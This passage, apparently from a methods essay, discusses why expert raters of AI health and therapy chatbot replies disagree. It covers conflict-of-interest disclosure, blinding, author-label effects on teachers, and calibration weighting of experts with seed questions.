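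Two of the statistics are weaker evidence than they seem. When Rater A gave a 4 on boundaries, Rater C gave a 2 in 96 per cent of cases, but Rater C gave a 2 to 92 per cent of all replies. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that some psychiatrists scored high where others scored low. A constant gap between raters would also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, they would always differ by two points, while two scores drawn at random from the whole set would match about half the time. Alpha would be close to −1, even though neither rater's scores depended on the replies.

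The direction of the scale is a more serious problem for the argument that Rater C's scores were coherent. On the scale the psychiatrists used, a 5 meant no foreseeable harm, so by giving high scores on the two harm factors, Rater C rated the replies safer than either of the other psychiatrists did. Jafari and colleagues read those scores as a sign that Rater C saw the most danger in the replies, which would fit the low scores for empathy and boundaries. If Rater C read the scale upside down, the scores contain a mistake that a school of thought can't explain.

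Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The result does show that calibrated experts can differ too much for their average rating to be trustworthy. They have released the ratings, so anyone can subtract each psychiatrist's average rating and see how much disagreement remains.

### What divided the HealthBench physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, by Borgohain and Mariathas, found very little difference between individual physicians. It examined 60,896 judgments in which a physician marked a criterion as met or not met. The physician accounted for 2.4 per cent of the variance in those marks and the criterion (the rubric) for 15.8 per cent, while neither explained the remaining 81.8 per cent. Seven physicians had unusual pass rates, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06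 of a percentage point.

The 2.4 per cent physician share and the psychiatrists' ICCs measure different things and cannot be compared, although both can look like low scores for agreement. An ICC of 0.087 is poor because it means that differences between replies explain less than a tenth of the variance. The low physician share is a good sign, since it means that physicians hardly differ in how strictly they grade overall.

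The 81.8 per cent of variance includes differences between answers that both graders noticed, so only part of it is disagreement. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Physicians marked 77 per cent of criteria as met, so two who graded at random with that pass rate would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or 35.4 per cent of cases. They disagreed on 22.5 per cent. Chance-corrected agreement is therefore about 1 − 0.225 ÷ 0.354 = 0.36, which means that graders shared roughly 36 per cent of the variance. The criterion explains 16 points of that. The other 20 or so come from the 81.8 per cent, leaving about 60 points of disagreement that a physician's general leniency doesn't explain.

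Missing information explained a little of the disagreement. A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 13.2 per cent of cases with no uncertainty and on 13.4 per cent of those where medicine has no settled answer. Where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, they disagreed on 28.0 per cent, and the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times those for cases with no uncertainty. Graders may disagree more on these cases because each imagines a different patient. Rater B gave the same reason in the psychiatrist study: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Missing information may also have caused some of the disagreement that Jafari and colleagues attribute to clinical philosophy, because their psychiatrists knew nothing about the users beyond a short message.

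The uncertainty tags explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether graders disagreed, and most of that variation remains unexplained. Some of it may arise because physicians don't always give the same case the same grade twice. Borgohain and Mariathas had no repeated grades to check this, but they cite a study in which pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

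### Why the two studies look so different

The HealthBench result doesn't rule out a clash of schools, because the physician's share reflects only differences in general leniency. Suppose half the graders pass only answers that recommend an immediate blood test, and the other half pass only answers that advise waiting. If the answers are split equally between the two kinds, every physician passes 50 per cent of them, and the physician's share of the variance is zero even though the two groups disagree about every answer. Their disagreement would be part of the 81.8 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas had no information on the physicians' schools of thought, and had to infer even their specialties from the cases they graded.

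The scale also affects how much raters can differ. Suppose two therapists rank ten sessions in the same order, but one scores each session a point lower. On a scale from 1 to 5, they disagree on all ten. If they mark each session only as a pass or a fail, with 3 as the lowest pass, they disagree only on sessions that the more generous therapist gives a 3. The psychiatrists' five-point scales let Rater C's strictness show in almost every score, while a yes-or-no question would often have hidden it.

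The HealthBench physicians also answered narrower questions than the psychiatrists, checking whether an answer met a stated criterion rather than judging how much warmth a reply conveyed. The three experts in empathic communication recruited by Kumar and colleagues agreed more than the psychiatrists did, with a median weighted kappa of 0.58 across 21 questions, and they agreed most when they could look for something definite in the text.

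The number of raters also matters. One unusual psychiatrist is a third of a panel of three but would have little effect among 186 physicians. But all three psychiatrists scored every reply, so a consistent difference between two of them was easy to see. In HealthBench, 94 per cent of cases had exactly two graders, and a disagreement between two graders doesn't show which one is unusual.

### How to find the cause of a disagreement

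A developer can separate the main causes of disagreement by planning for them before scoring starts. Each rater should first write down which school she belongs to and what she looks for in a good session, as Jafari and colleagues now recommend. Otherwise the researchers may group the raters into schools afterwards to fit the scores. Giving raters any missing facts about the patient also helps, because raters with different patients in mind can appear to have different philosophies.

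Every rater should then score some sessions twice, a few weeks apart and in a new order, so that she is less likely to remember her first scores. Each school needs at least two raters. The developer can compare the squared difference between two scores for the same session, averaged over many sessions. The table shows three invented results.

| Source of the two scores | Careless raters | Strong individual habits | Two schools |
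|---|---|---|---|
| The same therapist twice | 2.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two therapists from one school | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Two therapists from different schools | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The bottom row is the same in all three columns, so a developer with one therapist from each school and no repeated scores could not tell these situations apart. The cause can be worked out from the other rows, because half the average squared difference between two scores is their variance. In the last column, a therapist's own inconsistency contributes 0.2, differences between colleagues contribute (1.0 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.3, and differences between schools contribute (3.0 − 1.0) ÷ 2 = 1.0, or two-thirds of the disagreement. In the first column, therapists' own inconsistency accounts for 87 per cent, so clearer instructions or more raters would help.

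With two raters per school, the comparison is possible but not convincing. There are only three ways to divide four therapists into two pairs, so the real schools would look like the best division one time in three by luck alone. With four therapists from each school, there are 35 ways to divide them into two equal groups, so luck would produce that result only one time in 35.

The distribution of scores for a single session can also help. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 have the same average as 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, but only the first set has two peaks. If each peak comes from a different school, the raters in the two schools probably want different things. If both peaks include raters from both schools, the session may be open to two readings, perhaps because the patient's message could be a joke or a threat. Three raters are too few to show such a pattern in one session.

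Interviews work best after these comparisons, when the developer knows which sessions to ask about. Raters should explain their scores before they see anyone else's. The developer could then ask each therapist to predict how the other school scored the same session. A therapist who predicts the other school's score of 1 and can explain it probably understands that school's standard and rejects it. If the 1 surprises the therapist, either of the two raters may have missed something in the transcript.

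### Combining a 5 and a 1

Suppose a patient with depression tells a chatbot that she hasn't left her flat for four days. The chatbot suggests a ten-minute walk every morning and asks her to record her mood afterwards. Three therapists from the invented school each give the reply a 5, because it gets her moving and sets homework. Three therapists from a second school give it a 1, because they believe a therapist should first find out what is keeping her indoors. Repeated scores and interviews confirm that none of the six scores was a mistake.

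| Method | Score for the reply |
|---|---|
| Mean | 3 |
| Median | 3, but 5 or 1 if either school has one more rater |
| Discussion to consensus | Anything from 1 to 5, depending on who gives way |
| Separate scores | 5 and 1 |
| Jury with two seats for the invented school and four for the second | Average of 2.3 |
| Model of rater bias | Depends on how the raters scored other sessions |

The mean makes sense if the reply has one true quality and each school misjudges it in a different direction, as the earlier calculations in favour of mixed panels assumed. If the schools have different aims, there is no single quality to estimate, and using the mean of 3 amounts to deciding that each school's aims deserve half the credit. Jafari and colleagues rightly call that a policy choice. A bland reply that all six therapists scored 3.5 would outscore the walk, so a chatbot trained on averages could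 learn to write replies that neither school would choose.

The median protects a panel's result from one extreme score, but when the panel is split, a single member can decide the result, as can happen on a RAND panel.

Discussion is most useful when somebody has missed a fact. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators answered questions about cancer patients' records. A senior haematologist then reviewed their disagreements with both answers side by side, and separated small errors and differences in detail from conclusions that would lead to different treatment. This kind of adjudication works well when the record contains the answer. If the adjudicator were instead a therapist from one of the two schools, the adjudicated score would mostly reflect that therapist's school.

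Separate scores preserve the disagreement but leave the developer to decide what to do about it. A rule that every reply must get at least a 3 from both schools would reject the walk. It would also give each school a veto, and with five or six schools, hardly any replies might pass.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets users choose the weights openly. The system learns to predict how each individual in a dataset would label a new item. The user specifies the make-up of the jury, for instance six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws people who fit, predicts their votes and averages them, then reports the median of those averages. Because it models individuals, it doesn't assume that everyone in a group thinks alike. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge toxic comments, their choices changed 14 per cent of the classifications.

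Six therapists could not supply enough ratings to train such a system, but a developer can apply the same idea by hand. If most of the chatbot's users will come from clinics of the second school, the developer might give that school four of the six jury seats. The average rating is then (2 × 5 + 4 × 1) ÷ 6 = 2.3. Jury weighting can't show that these weights are right, but it makes them explicit, so critics can dispute them. The developer should choose the weights before seeing the scores, because otherwise it could pick the ones that favor its product.

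Statistical models of rater bias attempt to recover a true score from differing habits. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project with more than 4,200 country experts, uses one to measure things like freedom from political killings. About five experts rate each country and year, and a plain average could mislead because, as Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) put it in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly.'" Their model has two steps:

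perceived value = true value + random error

score = the category whose thresholds the perceived value falls between

Experts differ in their thresholds and in the typical size of their errors. A strict expert needs to perceive more freedom before giving a 3. To estimate the thresholds, V-Dem asks experts to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary countries, and some also rate a second real country. An expert who gives an imaginary country a 2 where most others give it a 3 probably has higher thresholds, so the model adjusts that expert's other scores. It also gives more weight to experts whose errors seem smaller. A developer could do the same by having every therapist score the same few written sessions, which would help most when different therapists rate different chatbots.

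The model's estimate for the walk depends on the rest of the data. If the second school gives nearly every session a 1, the model will attribute that school's low scores to high thresholds. A 1 then carries little information, so the estimate will rest mainly on the invented school's 5s. If the two schools agree about most other sessions, the model will treat the split as large random errors and put the reply somewhere in the middle. Neither estimate reflects the schools' different aims. Pemstein and colleagues say that their model "largely assumes away" systematic biases other than differences in thresholds. The model also assumes one true value, which is more reasonable for political killings than for the quality of a reply to someone who can't leave her flat.

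*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes a more elaborate model, which estimates traits such as a rater's consistency and response style and adjusts for these traits before measuring how well two raters agree. With the three psychiatrists, this adjustment might remove much of Rater C's strictness about boundaries. That would be an improvement if Rater C only tends to give low scores, but if Rater C is strict out of a belief that a chatbot must always tell people it is an AI, the adjustment would discard a professional opinion.

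For the walk, separate scores are the best starting point, because the developer can calculate any of the others from them later. The 5 alone would support a claim of fidelity, but a developer who claims benefit must also publish the 1. The developer can also ask the second school's therapists whether they object to the walk itself or only to suggesting it so soon. If the timing is the problem, all six therapists might give a 4 to a reply that first asks what is keeping her indoors and then suggests the walk.

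## Disclosure, exclusion and blinding

A therapist of the invented school who gives the ten-minute walk a 5 may sincerely think it is the best advice. She may also teach at the institute and hope that a good result for the chatbot will fill her course. A developer can't tell from her score whether that hope influenced it. The developer can ask raters about such interests and exclude some of them, hide who wrote the replies, or have raters follow a fixed procedure. Committees that write medical guidelines have detailed rules for disclosure and exclusion, because the doctors who know a treatment best often earn money from it.

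### How guideline committees treat interests

The US Institute of Medicine (2011) set standards under which candidates for a guideline committee declare their interests in writing before selection. The declaration covers intellectual and institutional activities as well as commercial work, including services that provide a large part of a clinician's income. Ideally, no committee member has a conflict of interest, but the Institute accepted that some committees need specialists who make their living from the treatment in question.

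The Guidelines International Network, a worldwide association of guideline developers, allows experts with conflicts of interest to join a discussion if the opinions in it are balanced. Under its principles, however, nobody with a direct financial conflict should decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

NICE (2025), which writes guidance for the National Health Service in England, says an interest becomes a conflict when a reasonable person would think it could impair the member's judgement. Interests include having "published a clear opinion" on the matter and holding office in a professional body. The World Health Organization's *Declaration and management of interests*, a chapter of its handbook for guideline writers, treats published opinions similarly, but warns that disclosing a conflict is not enough to manage it.

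| | Institute of Medicine | NICE | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of members with conflicts | A minority at most | No fixed share, but nobody who would probably miss more than half of the discussions | A minority at most, with opposing views balanced |
| Chair | No conflicts | On a single-topic guideline, no direct interest of any kind in what it covers | No financial conflicts, and other kinds avoided if possible |
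| Member with a conflict | Explains to the group how it could influence the work | Declares it, or speaks but doesn't decide, or leaves | Declares it, or speaks but doesn't decide, or leaves |

Some committees also bar authors from voting. According to *Esophageal cancer practice guidelines 2022 edited by the Japan esophageal society*, members could not vote at the consensus conference if they had written a paper used as evidence for the guideline.

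On a panel that never meets, scoring is equivalent to voting, so a therapist could speak without voting by explaining the method to the raters and answering their factual questions, but not scoring anything. NICE gives expert witnesses a similar role. Because witnesses don't take part in the decision, NICE may invite one with a serious conflict if the field has very few experts. WHO also keeps employees of interested companies out of the meetings that settle recommendations, even when it needs information from them. By that standard, the developer's staff could describe how the chatbot works but should not score its replies or settle disagreements about them.

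A rating panel may have no chair, but whoever writes the scoring instructions, sets the entry test and decides what happens when raters disagree can influence every score. NICE's examples suggest whom to choose. A cardiologist known for research on heart failure could not chair its guideline on acute heart failure, but a psychiatrist who treats adults for anxiety and depression could chair one on eating disorders in young people. So for ratings of benefit, someone who wrote the school's textbook is a poor choice to write the instructions, and a therapist who treats depression by another method is a better one.

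The limits on numbers are harder to meet. Nine of the twelve therapists willing to rate the invented school's chatbot have ties to its institute. If those ties count as conflicts and members with conflicts must be a minority, the panel can have at most five members, the three others and two of the nine. If income from practising the therapy also counts, as it can under the Institute of Medicine's standards, all twelve may have conflicts and the school can't supply a panel. NICE is more lenient. It doesn't treat a salaried job providing a service as a specific interest, and is most concerned about private income that depends on how often a clinician performs the procedure under discussion.

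### Whether conflicts go with favourable recommendations

The best summary of the evidence is Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports*, a review of 21 studies published up to early 2020. It compares how often documents by authors with and without financial conflicts recommended a drug or device.

| Type of document | Ratio of favourable recommendations | 95 per cent interval |
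|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

A ratio of 1.26 means that if 50 of every 100 documents without conflicts were favourable, 63 of every 100 with conflicts would be. The separate estimates for the four types of document are each compatible with no difference, and the reviewers decided to combine them only after planning the separate analyses. Fifteen of the studies also compared documents that could differ in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered. Still, all four estimates point in the same direction, and an association of roughly this size is plausible.

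The review has very little on intellectual conflicts. In its one study of professional interests, guidelines with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening. But the study covered only 12 guidelines, and the confidence interval for that ratio ran from 0.92 to 4.77. The comparisons of people who perform a procedure with people who don't are stronger evidence that such interests matter, but they also don't show which group is right. So a developer has better grounds for excluding raters with a financial stake in its product than for excluding those who believe in the method.

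Disclosure rules fail if people don't follow them. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines from Danish medical societies. Only one contained a conflict-of-interest statement, which covered three of its four authors. The researchers found conflicts for 135 of the 254 authors, or 53 per cent, mostly from consultancy, advisory boards and paid speaking.

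Exclusion is not much more dependable. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* covered 41 organisations whose policies required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts. Of these, 25 had issued a guideline for which most committee members disclosed financial ties to medical companies. Some of those ties may have been unrelated to the guideline's subject, in which case the organisation broke no rule. But a reader who knew only the policy would not have expected most members to have such ties.

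NICE checks candidates' declarations against published research and a public register of drug company payments, so it relies less on their honesty and memory. A developer can similarly check declarations against the institute's list of teachers, its course programmes and the authors named in its textbook.

### The case against excluding commitment

Excluding everyone with an intellectual interest would rule out nearly everyone who knows the subject. WHO's chapter calls non-financial conflicts "ubiquitous and not inherently bad". Someone who has spent fifteen years on a therapy will have opinions about it, and a therapist who claims to have none may not have thought much about it.

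Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, object to calling nonfinancial interests "conflicts". They argue that substantial evidence shows money biases research, and that lumping beliefs together with payments makes both harder to deal with. Their opening example is a smoker's court case against Imperial Tobacco in Scotland, in which the judge contended that the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones. For interests in general, they propose fair representation and accountability.

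The opposing view has some support. *Understanding “interests”* (2025) describes growing evidence that non-financial interests can cause problems, and lists beliefs, career advancement, and the desire to get along with others or gain status. An unpaid rater may still want the method she has spent her career on to look good.

For a rating panel, both positions lead to much the same practice. The developer should find out about raters' intellectual commitments and balance them, and exclude a rater only if her own work is under test, for example because she wrote the chatbot's instructions. Li estimates that ignoring reviewers' ties to applicants would have reduced quality at the NIH by about 3 per cent, which is another reason not to exclude committed experts. Similarly, when a NICE committee on a contentious topic needs people with strong views, NICE tries to appoint people whose views differ.

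It is difficult to recruit a balanced panel if the method's critics don't know it well enough to rate it. Therapists who trained at the institute and later left are most useful in that case. They may be biased against the method, so they should fill in the same disclosure form as everyone else.

### What a rater should disclose

Guideline forms are a good starting point. The form used by the Guidelines International Network, GIN (2025), has separate entries for scientific interests, academic interests and leading roles in training institutes, and covers the current year and the previous three. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* describes a 2022 framework by Akl and colleagues that also counts an employer's gain from providing more of a service. For an AI study, the form should cover at least five subjects:

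| Subject | What to ask | What the answer is for |
|---|---|---|
| Method practised | Which methods did you train in, and which have you used with patients in the past year? | Deciding who is an insider, and finding people who trained in the method and left it |
| Income from the method | What share of your income comes from treating, teaching, supervising or royalties? Does your employer sell the treatment? | Checking whether scores rise or fall with income |
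| Ties to the developer | Has the developer paid you or your employer, given you shares or asked for your advice? Do you expect more work from it? | Deciding whom to exclude |
| Published positions | What have you said in print or in public about whether the method works? | Balancing the panel, and choosing who writes the instructions |
| Attitude to AI in the field | Do you use AI at work? Should a chatbot deliver this treatment? Would its success help or harm your practice? | Checking whether the panel leans towards enthusiasts or sceptics |

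Raters should answer the questions about AI before they see any of its replies, since reading bad ones could change their views. The usual time limits on disclosure work better for payments than for training in a therapeutic framework. Although a ten-year-old fee may no longer matter, a course taken twenty years ago can still determine what a therapist looks for in a session.

Any limit on the size of a financial tie is partly arbitrary. WHO excludes anyone who owns more than $5,000 of shares in a company whose product a guideline covers, but it acknowledges in its chapter that no evidence supports a particular threshold and that even small gifts can change behaviour. It also found no data to justify treating money paid to an expert's employer differently from money paid to the expert.

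The form is most useful if the developer compares it with the scores. Suppose the nine therapists with ties to the institute give the chatbot an average of 4.6 and the three without ties give it 3.8. The panel's average is 4.4, which is above a pass mark of 4.2, but only because of the nine. Three therapists are too few to show that the ties caused the gap. The report should still state the gap, because readers couldn't learn of it from a statement that "some raters declared interests".

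Publishing every rater's disclosure answers may identify individuals in a field with only a dozen experts. WHO keeps completed disclosure forms confidential and publishes a summary of the interests and how it handled them. A developer could likewise publish the number of raters in each category and their average score.

### Hiding who wrote a reply

Blinding guards against bias from some interests that a developer can't exclude. A therapist who fears that chatbots will take her patients can't mark down their replies if she doesn't know which ones they wrote.

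Removing names isn't enough to blind evaluators, who can also recognise a chatbot's replies by their length, headings, bullet points and flawless spelling. These differences are best addressed before anyone writes, by giving the chatbot and the human therapists the same patient information, word limit and layout. If the replies already exist, an editor can put them into one format, and a clinician who doesn't know who wrote each one can check that the advice is unchanged.

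Editing replies to hide who wrote them can also remove real merits. A long reply may be better because it covers more, and cutting it to the length of a colleague's forty-word reply would hide that. To check for this, half the raters can score the original replies and half the matched ones. If the chatbot leads by 0.8 points on the originals and by 0.3 on the matched versions, more than half of its lead came from length and presentation. Patients may value those things, but they are not evidence of better clinical judgement.

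Disclaimers are harder to deal with. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, Rater C wanted every reply to say that it came from an AI. Including that sentence reveals the source to the rater, but a reply without it can't earn the marks for disclosure. The developer could remove disclaimers from the replies used for blind rating and have raters judge them separately after submitting their other scores.

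Matching is much easier when comparing two versions of an AI system. In the study by Narayanswamy and colleagues, clinicians compared health summaries that all came from Gemini, so they could learn little from the style. They might still have noticed that one summary mentioned a condition and another didn't, but that was part of what the study was testing.

The developer can check whether blinding worked by asking raters who they think wrote each reply, how sure they are and why. These questions should come after all the scoring, because asking them earlier would prompt raters to look for clues. With 200 replies, half of them from the chatbot, a rater who guessed at random would nearly always get between 43 and 57 per cent right. The diabetes specialists in the study by Guo and colleagues did far better than that, so the blinding mostly failed.

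A high rate of correct guesses about who wrote each reply doesn't prove that the scores were biased. If the chatbot's replies are better and raters expect them to be, raters can guess the author from the quality. To separate bias from quality, researchers have to change the author label while keeping the text the same.

### What happens when the label changes

*Why do experts miss AI's errors* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they could correct. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that another teacher had given the score, and told the rest that an AI system had. They also varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part.

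The study measured the distance between a teacher's corrected mark and an objective rating of the work. When the original score was too harsh, that distance was 22 per cent larger if teachers thought an AI had done the grading than if they thought a colleague had. For example, a student left 10 marks short of a fair result under the colleague label would be left about 12 marks short under the AI label. When the original score was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference.

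The teachers seem to have taken harshness from an AI as a sign of competence, rather than simply trusting or distrusting AI. In the researchers' analysis, the teachers' beliefs about the algorithm's ability and responsibility accounted for more than half of the effect. This finding is less secure because the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random.

Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Evaluations that admit only experts who already use AI, as POLLUX did, may therefore select the people most inclined to accept such grades.

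The teachers were correcting a mark, while most panels judge advice, so a developer can't simply adjust its own scores up or down by 22 per cent. The result applies most directly where experts review marks given by an AI judge. Those experts should give their own mark before they see the AI's.

A developer can run a small version of the experiment on its own panel by dividing 40 replies into two sets and 12 therapists into two groups. It tells one group that a chatbot wrote the first set and a colleague wrote the second, and tells the other group the reverse. Every reply then has scores under both labels, and each therapist scores replies under both, so differences in strictness between therapists cancel out. If the chatbot label lowers scores by half a point, the developer knows roughly how much a failure of blinding could distort the results. The developer must tell the therapists afterwards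 that some of the labels were false.

### What blinding leaves in view

Evaluators who are blinded to the author can still recognise the method. A therapist of the invented school who reads a request to record one's mood after a walk will recognise the kind of homework she sets.

Suppose the chatbot follows her school, a human therapist follows the second school, and both their replies have a true quality of 3. She adds a point for homework, so the chatbot gets a 4 and the human a 3. Perfect blinding would not change either score. If the human therapist also came from her school and set homework, both would get a 4 and the comparison would be fair. Blinding therefore works best when the chatbot and the human therapists use the same method.

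Rewording won't hide the method, because the homework is part of the treatment and raters have to see it to judge fidelity. If only one company has built a chatbot for this school of therapy, a therapist who suspects that a machine wrote the reply can also work out which company built it. Blinding doesn't change a shared preference for a method, but a panel chosen by the quotas and weights described earlier can balance it.

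### Structured procedures and unseen bias

Experts might also correct their own bias if they had to reason more carefully, for example by using the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Heuer devised for intelligence analysts. The analyst lists the possible explanations, then the evidence, and marks whether each item fits, contradicts or is neutral towards each explanation. She deletes items that fit all the explanations equally, since they can't help her choose. She then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more evidence for it. Acklin and Velasquez included the procedure in their proposed method for assessing criminal responsibility.

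Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, tested whether analysing competing hypotheses reduces experts' allegiance to whoever hired them. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students the same ambiguous file on a suspected case of child sexual abuse. All had passed a short test on how experts assess whether a statement is credible. Each participant read in a letter and a phone-call summary that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. About half then used the competing-hypotheses procedure, and the rest followed the standard German approach.

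Participants rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100 and named the evidence that persuaded them most. Otzipka and Volbert scored that evidence from −1 (all of it favoured the defence) to +1 (all of it favoured the other side).

| Hired by | Credibility, standard approach | Credibility, competing hypotheses | Evidence, standard approach | Evidence, competing hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
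| Alleged victim's lawyer | 27.6 | 26.8 | −0.66 | −0.71 |
| Court | 24.2 | 31.6 | −0.72 | −0.78 |
| Defence | 21.5 | 19.0 | −0.80 | −0.94 |

The credibility ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups, but the choice of evidence did. People hired by the defence chose evidence more favourable to the defence than people hired by the victim's lawyer did. The procedure had no significant effect on either measure. The gap in evidence between the two sides was slightly wider with the procedure (0.23) than without it (0.14), though a difference that small could easily be chance.

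The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Otzipka and Volbert recruited fewer than the 206 participants they had planned for, and more than half were still students. The letters produced only weak allegiance, so there was little of it to remove. The comparison group was also reminded to consider alternative hypotheses, as German courts require, so the study shows only that a more elaborate form of the exercise had no detectable benefit over a simpler one.

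Simpler forms have not worked well either. Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments by Sauerland and colleagues in which neither telling people to weigh the evidence on both sides nor giving them three alternative scenarios reduced allegiance. Arbiyah and colleagues presented an alternative scenario before participants read the file. They found a very small effect, and only after pooling two experiments.

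Part of the difficulty may be that experts underestimate their own bias. Forensic evaluators in the surveys that Acklin and Velasquez review saw more bias in colleagues than in themselves, so they had little reason to use a correction they thought only others needed. The same tendency weakens some disclosure rules. On GIN's form, people judge for themselves whether each interest bears on the guideline. The Institute of Medicine wants members to explain how their conflicts could influence them, and the Japanese society relied on members to declare themselves unable to vote. A developer does better to ask raters for facts, such as who paid them and what they teach, and have someone else decide what those facts imply.

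Structure seems to help more when it is built into the scoring tool. In the experiment by Murrie and colleagues, which side hired the expert affected scores more on a checklist of psychopathic traits that requires clinical judgement than on a more standardised risk scale. Acklin and Velasquez cite research in which structured assessments predicted violence better than unstructured opinion. For a chatbot, this suggests asking evaluators whether a reply mentioned an emergency number rather than whether it handled the crisis well. But a standard tool can also lead every evaluator to repeat the same error. If the invented school writes the checklist and includes a line for homework, outsiders who follow it will add the extra point too.

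Changing who hires the raters may be more promising than asking them to resist their client. In the German experiment, participants working for the court chose evidence that fell, on average, between the evidence chosen for each side, though it did not differ significantly from either. A university or professional body could recruit and pay the therapists without telling them who made the chatbot or which result the developer hopes for. The therapists would then have no client to please, though they would still have the framework of their school of therapy.

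## Checking a panel against evidence its members do not control

Even with independent hiring and blinding, every therapist's score would include the extra point for homework. A developer can't tell from the scores alone whether that point reflects quality or an error in the therapists' shared framework, so the developer needs evidence that doesn't come from the framework.

How far outside the school we must look for that fact depends on the error. Therapists from a rival school could notice the homework habit, but not a mistake that every psychotherapist learns in training. Data on patients' later health could reveal both errors.

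### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised the best-known method for testing experts on questions that already have answers. Analysts have used his "classical model" to estimate risks from nuclear plants, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. As Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, the experts answer the real questions and also "seed" questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know.

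For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure and a high figure. She thinks the truth is equally likely to be above or below the middle estimate, and has a 5 per cent chance of being below the low figure and a 5 per cent chance of being above the high one. If she judges her own uncertainty well, the truth will fall into the four resulting intervals 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The model measures how far she departs from this:

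D = 2 × N × the sum of s × ln(s ÷ p)

N is the number of seed questions, p is the expected share for each interval and s is her actual share. Her calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least as large, using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A second score, informativeness, is higher for narrower ranges. For one question it is the sum of p × ln(p ÷ r), where r is the fraction of all possible values that each interval covers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the analyst can give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a chosen level.

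Suppose two therapists estimate what percentage of depressed patients recovered at each of ten clinics. They give the same middle estimates, but one's ranges are 40 percentage points wide and the other's are 10.

| | Cautious therapist | Confident therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer (low, middle, high) | 20, 40, 60 | 35, 40, 45 |
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
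| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Informativeness | 0.56 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.003 |
| Weight | 99 per cent | 1 per cent |

The confident therapist's ranges are more informative, but they miss the truth at six of the ten clinics, so her opinion hardly counts. Small differences in calibration mean much less. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers differed only in four middle estimates, which for one of them happened to equal the truth exactly. That expert scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83, the highest score possible with ten questions. Hanea and Nane recommend using at least 15 questions.

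The calibration score can also reveal an error that all the therapists share. If the whole school overestimates recovery, the true figure might fall below every therapist's low estimate at four clinics and above the middle estimate at only one. Each therapist would then score about 0.002, even if they all agreed closely. Weighting their estimates could not correct the error, because the weights always add up to 100 per cent and can only shift influence from one mistaken therapist to another. A developer should therefore look at the calibration scores before using them as weights.

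### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi compared the two approaches in 49 studies with 530 experts (*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, 2020). They used about four-fifths of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test the panels. The weighted panel had the higher product of calibration and informativeness in 42 of the 49. Its ranges were narrower, but its average calibration was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54). About three-quarters of the individual experts failed the calibration test at the 5 per cent level.

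Cooke has a stake in this result, and the comparison uses the same product that sets the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises the second objection against an earlier comparison, in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. The distance between a panel's middle estimate and the truth is a fairer measure. By that measure, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining the ranges with performance weights. When the full ranges were combined, performance weights therefore gave a typical error only about 12 per cent smaller than equal weights did.

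The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the weights of seven experts each ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which 13 questions were used to set them. For a small panel of therapists, asking for ranges is probably more useful than calculating weights.

Seed questions also let researchers measure how far experts share errors, which a panel's ordinary scores can't show. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert aggregation with dependence*, recorded whether each expert's middle estimate was above or below the truth. They rejected the hypothesis of independence in about half the panels they tested. Among eight experts in a nuclear safety study, the average correlation was 0.55. On 8 of the 23 questions, none of their middle estimates was above the truth, which would happen less than once, on average, if their errors were unrelated. Among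 five property investors forecasting office rents, the correlation was 0.32.

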